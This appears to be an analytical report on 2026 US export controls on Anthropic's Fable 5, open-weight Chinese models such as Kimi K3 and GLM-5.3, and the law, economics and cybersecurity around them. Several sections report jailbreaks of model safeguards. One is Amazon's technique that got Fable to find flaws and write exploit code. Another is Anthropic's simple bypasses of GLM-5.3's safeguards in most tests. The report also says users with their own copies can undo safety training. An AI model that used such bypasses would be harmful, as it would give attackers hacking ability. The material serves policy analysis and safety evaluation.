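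Lutnick dropped the licence requirement completely in the letter of 30 June, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) also quotes. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce can bring the requirement back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane objects that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or appeal.

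Fable 5 also returned with a stricter filter. Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases the filter blocks the technique that led to the order, but that it stops more harmless coding requests.

### The stated reason

Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain what had created the risk. The order came after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way past Fable's safeguards.

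The government and Anthropic describe this jailbreak differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version, as given by the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company later added that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

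Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all the models it tested, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the order did not keep anyone from getting the abilities described in Amazon's report, because anyone could download a model that had them.

However, Anthropic chose and ran these tests, and the easy tasks in the report don't show what else the jailbreak could have enabled. The company says the jailbreak exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, and that CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has published no technical evidence to support its position. On the public evidence, the case for an emergency looks weak, though officials may have known more than they disclosed.

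Some people suspected retaliation, since the Pentagon had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic for months and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. The government did ask OpenAI that same month to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers, but it did not issue an export order.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Commerce often uses such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

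Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military-intelligence users that applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for denying access to a law firm's employee in Toronto.

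Both grounds also require something to have been exported. The weights would be the obvious candidate, but they never left Anthropic's servers. A control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly anyone else. (For the same reason, the January 2025 control on closed weights wouldn't have helped Commerce against ordinary users.)

If Commerce treats access to the running model as the export, it has to overcome its own earlier positions. Inside the United States, a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 statement that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but does not see the weights or the code. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and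 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt about authority an agency already has.

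Commerce could answer that distillation turns access into a transfer of technology, and Anthropic's own February report on distillation would be useful evidence. But under the export rules, object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, does not count as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also takes many thousands of answers, so a limit on volume would address it better than a ban that covers even a single question from a foreigner.

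Under a more promising theory, each answer is the export. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. An answer containing a working attack program might qualify, and the user plainly receives it. An earlier article in Just Security argued that leading models can probably already generate controlled technical information, whatever happens to their weights.

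This theory supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Most of the models' answers have nothing to do with a controlled item, and he restricted the models without saying which answers were the problem. To justify blocking all foreign use on this basis, Commerce would need to show that Fable's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, a question that again depends on the disputed jailbreak.

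The best case for the order is practical. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, notes that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a cautious official would stop the transfer first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. The government can end a mistaken suspension, but it can't take back an attack method that a foreign intelligence service has already learned. This is a good argument for having an emergency power, but it doesn't establish that Congress had given Commerce one that covered hosted models.

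No court has decided whether the order exceeded any authority Congress had granted. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on that ground on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes an agency that would check an urgent claim within 72 hours and match the remedy to the problem, from a patch for a narrow jailbreak to a temporary restriction for a serious one. Ten days before the export control order, the president had signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

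### Open models that weekend

On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and advertised access without borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that all three announcements were responses to the order. This can be true only of their timing and advertising. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 on Saturday morning, Beijing time, which left Z.ai less than 19 hours of that day. It could write a new announcement or bring forward a planned release in that time, but it couldn't train a model. Rio's officials are also unlikely to have built, tested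 and approved theirs in two days.

It is also unclear whether people could download GLM-5.2 that weekend. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* dates the release of the model's open weights to some days after the order, so Z.ai may have announced the model before posting the files. Moonshot released another open model, Kimi K2.7-Code, in the same week.

It is uncertain how close these models came to Mythos. Transformer cites a simulated cyberattack that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview in three. One extra success in ten attempts could easily be luck. But both models are closed, so the result suggests that Anthropic had a close American rival and does not show how far behind the downloadable models were. Transformer accepts that parity with Mythos is unproven.

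### Did customers switch?

The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of open-weight models, which were much cheaper and nearly as capable. This is plausible, but the usage figures that people cite as evidence cover periods much longer than the shutdown.

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models grew from under 2% of tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. The two percentages don't measure exactly the same thing, but they give a rough idea of the existing trend. If the share rose steadily over about 18 months, then in 18 days, or 0.6 of a month, it would have risen by:

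*(61 − 2) ÷ 18 × 0.6 ≈ 2 percentage points*

An increase of that size during the shutdown would therefore not be evidence that the order had an effect. Detecting an effect would require weekly figures that separated Fable's former customers from everyone else and showed whether those who left came back in July.

Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, relays reports that the start-up Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to cut costs, and that Coinbase and Shopify had adopted Chinese open models for similar reasons. All three may well have done this even if Fable had stayed online. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite Singapore's national model and the Emirati K2-Think as examples of countries looking for alternatives, but both projects had adopted Qwen before 2026.

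Customers had used Fable for only three days, which also makes a mass switch to Chinese models unlikely. The easiest replacement was another Claude model, available through the same account. Losing Fable still hurt some customers, including Legion, which told the court that the loss was eroding its viability as a business.

A loss of trust might show up more slowly, in contracts and government plans. Spencer Fane advises companies to require their AI suppliers to show that they can substitute another model at short notice. The American defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted more independence. A buyer who takes this advice could choose an American model, so the order may have helped open-weight models in general more than Chinese ones in particular.

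### Closed models under control, open models free

The order succeeded in turning off Fable. Anthropic could do this within hours because the model ran on computers it controlled, whereas Z.ai could not switch off other people's copies of GLM-5.2. If Anthropic had posted Fable's weights, the published-information exclusion would also have exempted the model from export controls.

The security gained from such an order depends on what the next-best available model can do. If Anthropic's tests are right, there was apparently no benefit for the tasks in Amazon's report. For the full abilities of Mythos, there may have been a temporary benefit. Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months on average. If that lag also held for hacking, a control on a new American model would give defenders about seven months to fix their software before attackers could download a similar model.

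The June order also stopped all of Mythos's partners from using it for defensive work for two weeks. Exempting them from the start would have preserved more of the model's benefit to defenders.

Eighteen days and one company are too little evidence to judge whether controls on closed models reduce attacks. There is no public count of attacks that the order prevented, and no good measure of how many customers left permanently. The clearest lesson is that a ban on foreign users shuts out everyone if the developer can't verify nationality. A government considering another such order should expect that result.

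### Where controls could still reach open weights

In September the lawyer Joe Khawam addressed the harder case of downloadable models in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). He argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The main candidates are the period before publication, the chips used for training, and the services and assistance that developers buy from others.

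The government can still stop a release before publication, but Commerce would need a new rule, which would face the free-speech question from Bernstein's case. Such a rule would also reach Meta much more easily than Z.ai. An August article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow Chinese progress and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. A review that held back only the most dangerous American models would avoid most of that harm.

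Chip controls can affect Chinese developers, but they slow the developers' work more than they prevent it. Z.ai had been on the Entity List for 17 months when it released GLM-5.2, though without the listing it might have released a better model or released it sooner.

A company that can't buy chips may be able to rent them in another country. This raises the same legal problem as the June order, because the renter uses the chips remotely and nobody ships them. The Remote Access Security Act could matter more for rented chips than for chatbots, because a cloud company has far fewer customers renting thousands of chips than Anthropic has users.

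Export rules can also cover assistance. Americans already need a licence to support certain foreign military-intelligence users, even if they export nothing on the control list. This requirement could stop an American engineer from helping a foreign intelligence service fine-tune a downloaded model. It would not have stopped ChatBIT, because its makers needed Llama's weights but no help from Meta.

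None of these controls would affect the copies that people already have. The US government also has no direct way to make a Chinese company keep a finished model private. The Chinese government does, and it drafted its own export controls later in 2026.

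## July to September 2026: Kimi K3 and the effect of free models on competition

The Beijing company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, two weeks after Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, and published the weights on 27 July. Most earlier disputes about open models had been about security. K3 came close enough to the best closed models to also start an economic dispute about who will pay to train new base models if companies can download a nearly equal one for free.

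K3 was the largest open-weight model at the time, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it activates 104 billion for each token. Moonshot AI conceded in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The table's test scores come from Moonshot AI's later model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, and its prices come from *Model Drop*.

| | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
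|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $3 | $10 | $5 |
| Price per million output tokens | $15 | $50 | $30 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| SWE-Marathon (long programming jobs) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

Excluding vision tests, the card gives scores for all three models on 32 benchmarks, and K3 came first on nine. One of those wins, on SWE-Marathon, is doubtful because Fable's safeguards passed work to a fallback model in 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered Fable's score.

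Outsiders disagreed about how far K3 was behind the leading models. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the ATOM Report on open models, estimated three to five months in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, down from six to nine months. The blogger Zvi thought six months more likely in *On Kimi K3*. The gap was wider in hacking. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that CAISI and its British counterpart tested K3 and found it significantly below other leading models.

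K3 is not especially cheap to use. Moonshot charges more than three times as much for it as it did for Kimi K2.7. K3's output price is half of GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a customer saves nothing on output if K3 writes twice as many tokens for the same job. Zvi points out that Moonshot ran its tests at maximum effort, which typically takes many more tokens than similar tests of the two American models.

Running a private copy is expensive too. Willison (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends a system of at least 64 chips. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, 64 chips would cost about $184,000 a month, enough to buy 12 billion output tokens from Moonshot. The free weights are therefore most useful to very large users, to firms that must keep their data in-house, and to companies that can spread the cost over many customers by hosting the model.

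Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone use, change and sell K3, but hosting companies that sell access to the model itself need a separate agreement once they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. That figure includes revenue unrelated to K3. A naming rule like the one in Kimi K2.5's licence also applies to products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

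| Use of K3 | What the licence requires |
|---|---|
| A bank runs it for internal work only | No agreement and no label |
| A start-up with $5 million in yearly revenue sells API access | No agreement |
| A large cloud company sells API access | An agreement with Moonshot first |
| A coding tool that earns $25 million a month has K3 built in | The name "Kimi K3" on the screen |
| The same tool gets K3 from a host that Moonshot has certified | No agreement and no label |

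Microsoft, Amazon and Google exceed the hosting threshold many times over. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that Moonshot was negotiating a share of revenue with all three.

### What Washington considered

Four days after the launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described the administration's options, citing unnamed sources. In 2025 officials had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List and issuing a security advisory to discourage companies from using their models. They had also discussed an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department had drafted rules against the models under its supply-chain powers. Colleagues who feared stifling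 innovation had blocked these measures, but some of them had since left, and K3's launch revived the ideas.

Zhipu's listing showed that an Entity List designation does not stop Americans from downloading a company's models, so Axios overstates the effect on downloads when it describes a designation as effectively cutting off American access. A designation could matter more to an American host, which might need a licence to send Moonshot unpublished technical information while getting the model to run well. The liability order would probably have reduced use the most, since few companies can run K3 themselves. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), an article for the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), adds that an outright ban under emergency economic powers would conflict with an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of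 the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

Officials publicly defended open weights while accusing Moonshot of distilling Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for companies that covertly distilled models on an industrial scale. But Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that the administration had recently held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List to avoid friction with Beijing, even though a panel of agencies had approved the additions.

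The White House also left open models out of its August framework for reviewing AI before release. Developers can voluntarily submit closed models, and the text states that it does not restrict open models already released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

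### The economics of a free base model

A firm that builds on K3 does not need to raise money to train a base model or accept whatever price a closed developer sets. More firms can therefore sell products such as claims software for insurers, and competition among them should lower prices.

The same free model hurts companies that sell access to base models they paid to develop. If development costs *F*, and the company sells a million tokens for *p* and spends *c* to produce them, the number of millions it must sell to break even is:

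*F ÷ (p − c)*

If a model costs $1 billion to develop and $5 per million tokens to run, a developer charging $25 per million tokens breaks even after selling 50 trillion tokens. If competition from a free model forces the price down to $15, the developer must sell 100 trillion. Customers buy more when prices fall, but sales would have to double to make up for this 40% price cut.

A company that gives its model away has to earn money from something else. Alibaba sells the cloud computing that people use to run Qwen, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) says that AI revenue from this business now helps to justify about $17 billion a year in new infrastructure. Moonshot sells hosted access to K3 and can charge other large companies that host it. Three days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because, as Scientific American reports, demand had exceeded its computing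 capacity. This gave it an immediate reason to involve other hosts.

Free weights can also win customers for the next version. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that chooses its licence fee and how much to publish, a firm that adapts the developer's model, and a rival that arrives later. With practice, the firm gets better at adapting the first model, which gives it a reason to stay with the developer. But anything the developer publishes also makes the rival's model easier to adopt.

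The developer's best strategy depends on how much the customer firm learns. If the firm learns little, the developer should publish everything, charge a high fee and accept that the firm will leave. If the firm learns more, the developer should publish less and keep it as a customer. If the firm learns a great deal, the developer should lower its fee and publish more again, because the firm's experience now keeps it from leaving.

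A law that required full openness could backfire in this last case, because customers could leave so easily that the developer would stop trying to keep them and raise its fee. The problem can disappear if firms can apply their experience with one model to another. Xu and colleagues also hold the quality of the base models fixed, which makes loyalty look stronger than it has been in practice. Developers who knew Llama well still moved to Qwen when Qwen improved.

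### Does a free model count as predatory pricing?

Some critics see the free models as an attempt to ruin American competitors. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff making this kind of claim under US antitrust law must prove that the defendant priced below an appropriate measure of its costs and was likely enough to recover its losses later by charging more than a competitive market would allow.

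The Court did not say which measure of cost to use. Lower courts usually count the cost of supplying additional units and exclude money already spent on development. An extra copy of K3's weights costs Moonshot almost nothing, so a price of zero is barely below cost by that measure. If a court included the cost of training, a price of zero would be far below cost.

Moonshot charges for hosted access to K3, and its price probably covers the chips and power needed to run the model. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price. They had no training costs to recover, but they would lose money on each request if the price did not cover chips and power, though some may have accepted a loss to attract customers.

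Moonshot's accounts would help, but they aren't public because it filed for its Hong Kong share offering confidentially. TMTPost's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* puts its revenue at $300 million a year. In July it raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. It then sought more money at a valuation of $50 billion, about 167 times its annual revenue. Investors who pay that much expect far higher earnings later, but those earnings could come from growth without driving out competitors.

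Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, describes open-weight AI as a loss-making business. Z.ai's prospectus, for example, showed a loss of about 3 billion yuan for 2024 on revenue of about 312 million yuan. Such a loss mostly reflects research spending and does not prove that the company sold anything for less than it cost to supply.

The evidence of state support is also limited. State-owned China Mobile joined a group of investors that put more than $2 billion into Moonshot in May. It holds a stake alongside private shareholders such as Alibaba and Tencent, but buying shares is a subsidy only if the buyer overpays. Local governments' discounts on electricity are subsidies and may have lowered the cost of training K3, but there is no public figure for how much.

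The second part of the legal test is harder to meet. Stout doubts that a laboratory that gives away its models could later raise prices enough to recover the investment. Moonshot can't withdraw K3, so customers can keep using it unless K4's improvements are worth the price. Other suppliers would also limit what Moonshot could charge. Within days of K3's launch, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic left the market, Moonshot would still have to compete with Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

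Stout wrote four days before the weights and licence came out, and the licence's hosting clause weakens the argument a little. Moonshot can demand payment from the large companies best placed to undercut it, and K3 will lose value as a substitute as it ages. Moonshot can therefore profit in ordinary ways from later versions, licences and services. But charging customers for a better product is not the monopoly pricing that the test requires.

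A plaintiff could accuse the Chinese companies of acting together. American television makers made that accusation against Japanese rivals, but in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) the Supreme Court found it implausible that companies would share losses for two decades in the hope of a future monopoly.

A government might accept a permanent loss to gain influence abroad, and antitrust law is poorly suited to that. Trade law fits better. A dumping claim under US law requires proof that foreign sellers charged less than fair value and harmed an American industry, but not that they could recover their losses, so Stout's objection is weaker against a dumping claim than Stout suggests. The remedy would be hard to apply, because customs officials normally charge a dumping duty as a percentage of the value of imported goods, and a free download has no price and does not go through customs.

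### Would free models stop companies investing?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made the best-known argument against open models in a post of 17 July, which onusoz (2026) reproduced. He thought K3 was very good and did not believe distillation could explain its quality. He objected that open-weight models "deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending on things such as data centres. If private companies can't earn a return on new models, he expects governments to end up providing AI as public infrastructure. He recalled lobbyists asking him to support a federal data centre, costing at least $10 billion, where start-ups could train models and give them away. Ball now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, which earns most of its money from closed models.

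Lambert accepts the first part of this. Free models reduce the profits that closed laboratories can reinvest, and investors who foresee lower profits will provide less money. He nevertheless considers the result good for society, because AI spreads further through the economy, a few laboratories hold less power, and everyone gets more time to deal with new abilities. (His newsletter, Interconnects, is about open models, and it signed the industry letter described below.)

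Stout, writing for ICLE, replies that cheap substitutes often shift profits without ending investment. Linux copied many functions of Windows, and companies then built Android and much of the cloud business on Linux. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's position. If the best models are worth paying for, weaker free models pose little threat, and if customers switch to the free models, the premium was not worth paying. ICLE does not sell AI, but it accepts money from companies.

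The comparison with Linux is less reassuring than it looks, because thousands of people can each contribute a little code to Linux, while somebody has to pay for a large training run before knowing whether it will succeed. Ball's argument could also hold if free models only shorten the time during which a developer can charge a premium. Lambert estimates that the typical lead fell from about seven and a half months to four. A laboratory that earned its high margins only while it was ahead would have about half as long to earn them.

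Nobody has measured how much investment this would prevent. K3's debut triggered a sell-off in technology shares, which suggests that some investors shared Ball's view of future profits. But companies can keep spending when their share prices fall, and cheaper models may increase demand for chips and data centres.

### The industry letter and its signatories

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations published a letter defending open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They argued that customers could use cheap specialised models for most work and pay for the most powerful ones only when needed. They said customers could also avoid depending on one supplier and keep what they had learned from adapting a model. On security, the signatories said that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders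 can inspect open models for flaws.

They admitted that nobody controls weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They asked the government to pay for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared data and testing tools, and to avoid early restrictions. They also wanted it to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

Many of the signatories earn money when people use open models, whoever made them. NVIDIA offers K3 on its platform and sells the chips to run it, and Dell lists K3 for its servers. Fireworks AI hosts Kimi models, and DoorDash uses Chinese models. The letter calls for American leadership and never mentions China, so companies that build American open models could sign it alongside companies that profit from Chinese ones.

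Google, Amazon and OpenAI signed a later version of the letter, so Ball's employer formally supports open weights. That complicates the claim by David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. One of Axios' unnamed sources said that leading laboratories or their allies proposed a ban every few months. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios that he had not been involved in any such conversation. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, sells closed models and says that Moonshot copied them, so it would gain from restrictions on K3.

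### Is this Huawei again?

Some members of Congress compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. Chinese state lenders gave Huawei's customers cheap credit, and much of the world bought its equipment. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks. The approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and six years later the work is still unfinished.

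Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks the comparison doesn't apply to the weights, but does apply to what a government may adopt along with them. The owner of a downloaded model can copy it and keep it forever, and replacing it is much easier than replacing radio masts (DoorDash's slowest replacement took six months). But a government that adopts a Chinese model may also buy Chinese cloud services and chips, train its engineers on them, and come to rely on the next release.

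In 2006 Ethiopia accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese credit to build a national telephone network with equipment from ZTE, a state-controlled company. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek's model running on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. In spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their hardware the day DeepSeek released it.

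Sharma acknowledges that the dependence is still shallow, because moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, but forecasts that switching will get harder. The forecast applies best to governments that buy the whole package, and hardly at all to Airbnb, which runs Qwen through American providers. One could test it by watching whether the builders of regional models in Southeast Asia, who now use both American and Chinese base models, continue to use both.

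If Sharma is right, banning the weights would do little to help the United States abroad. Sharma wants the country to offer good open models of its own, along with affordable computing power and finance. Nvidia comes closest to doing this because it wants to sell chips, but its customers could become dependent on it.

### American open models

In July Lambert ranked eight laboratories by their best model. Moonshot came third and Z.ai fifth, both with open weights. The five American laboratories on the list, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Meta and Google, all had closed models. The American start-up Thinking Machines had just released an open model, Inkling, which Lambert called strong but not in K3's class. Xu and colleagues note that Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, its new model of April 2026.

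AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam as American open-weight models. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese.

The CREATE AI Act would make permanent a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power, data, software and training, according to Axios (2024). The House Science Committee first approved the bill in 2024, and approved a new version in June 2026, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. The bill would help universities study and adapt models, but it would not by itself pay for an American equivalent of K3.

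The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, aims to increase the use of existing American open models. The office of its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans, announced in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026) that a House subcommittee had passed it on 1 September. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to identify what stops people adopting these models and to work with companies to remove those barriers. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) adds that the department would publicise the risks of Chinese models. This might persuade buyers who see little difference between two models, but buyers who chose K3 because it was more capable would still have the same reason to use it.

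Congress could instead subsidise the use of American models, but Xu and colleagues found that in some conditions the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy and publishes less, so the firms that build on the model end up paying more. Congress would avoid that problem if it paid developers to train models on condition that they published the weights under a permissive licence.

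## August to October 2026: GLM-5.3 and China's draft export controls

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing company that the US government had put on its Entity List in January 2025, announced the open-weight model GLM-5.3 but did not release the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai would hold them back for two weeks, until 28 August, to test and strengthen the safeguards because it thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, regarded this as the first time a Chinese laboratory had delayed a release for safety reasons, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai spent the two weeks on tests with vetted security partners and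 then released the weights.

GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes the improvement to post-training, the stage in which developers train a text-predicting model to do particular kinds of work. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 therefore already had a model with the same base as the one Z.ai now wanted two weeks to check. CAISI, the US testing centre, had evaluated GLM-5.2 in July, but that test couldn't show what further training would add. Withers had raised this worry about open weights in 2024.

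Z.ai's own hacking scores need some care. On a benchmark called ExploitBench, it gave the model up to 300 rounds of interaction on each of 41 tasks and counted everything the model achieved in any of three revisions of a task. Suppose the model reaches some step of an attack in 30% of independent runs. The chance that the step appears at least once in three is:

*1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66*

Z.ai says these are the benchmark's official settings, so the score is still useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how often a single attempt succeeds. Another benchmark, CyberGym, mostly tests whether a model can trigger a flaw that has already been described, which is easier than finding a new one. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a software company's blog post, points out that when CyberGym's creators did look for new flaws, they got 759 crashes, and manual checking showed that 9 of these were previously unknown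 vulnerabilities.

### Four outside evaluations

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected defenders, and found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes GLM-5.3's results as close to Mythos Preview's but not equal to them.

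Irregular, a security company that also tests models for American laboratories, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Like the ExploitBench score, this result doesn't show how often a single attempt succeeds, but attackers can often try again.

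Japan's AI Safety Institute published the last of the four on 30 October. The institute focused on GLM-5.3's ability to write exploit code and found it more than twice that of the previous model, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

| Evaluator | Published | Main finding | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 17 September | The most cyber-capable open-weight model | Part of the US government, which competes with China over AI |
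| Anthropic | 29 September | Builds complete exploits; safeguards fail in 64–100% of simulated tests | Sells a rival model |
| Irregular | Late October | Completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once | Tests models for developers |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | More than double the previous model's ability to develop exploits | No model to sell |

These numbers can't be meaningfully combined, because each evaluator measured something different. A doubling could mean going from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. But all four point the same way, which matters most for judging Anthropic's report. Anthropic has something to gain from the finding. It loses customers to cheap open models, US agencies had alleged in September that Z.ai trained on Claude's outputs, and the report supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. If the report were the only evidence that GLM-5.3 was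 dangerous, readers would have good reason to wait for more, but evaluators with less to gain broadly agree with it about the model's abilities.

The results also bear on how long a restricted release protects anyone. In July the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Less than five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Defenders who had counted on the average lag of seven months would have had over two months less than they expected, although a model that comes close to Mythos Preview may still lack some of its abilities.

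### Weak safeguards

Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed on the Claude models that the researchers tested with safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious users.

This comparison favours a hosted model. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The effects of the training are built into the weights, but screening and monitoring are separate programs that someone running a private copy can leave out.

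Stronger safety training would not have solved the problem either, because people with their own copies can undo it. Better safeguards in GLM-5.3 would still have helped, mainly against people who lack the skill or patience to modify a model. For a competent criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, the decision to publish the weights mattered more than any safeguards. NIST had described GLM-5.2 as potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models, so Anthropic's figures may reflect different tests, a change in training, or both.

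### What defenders gain

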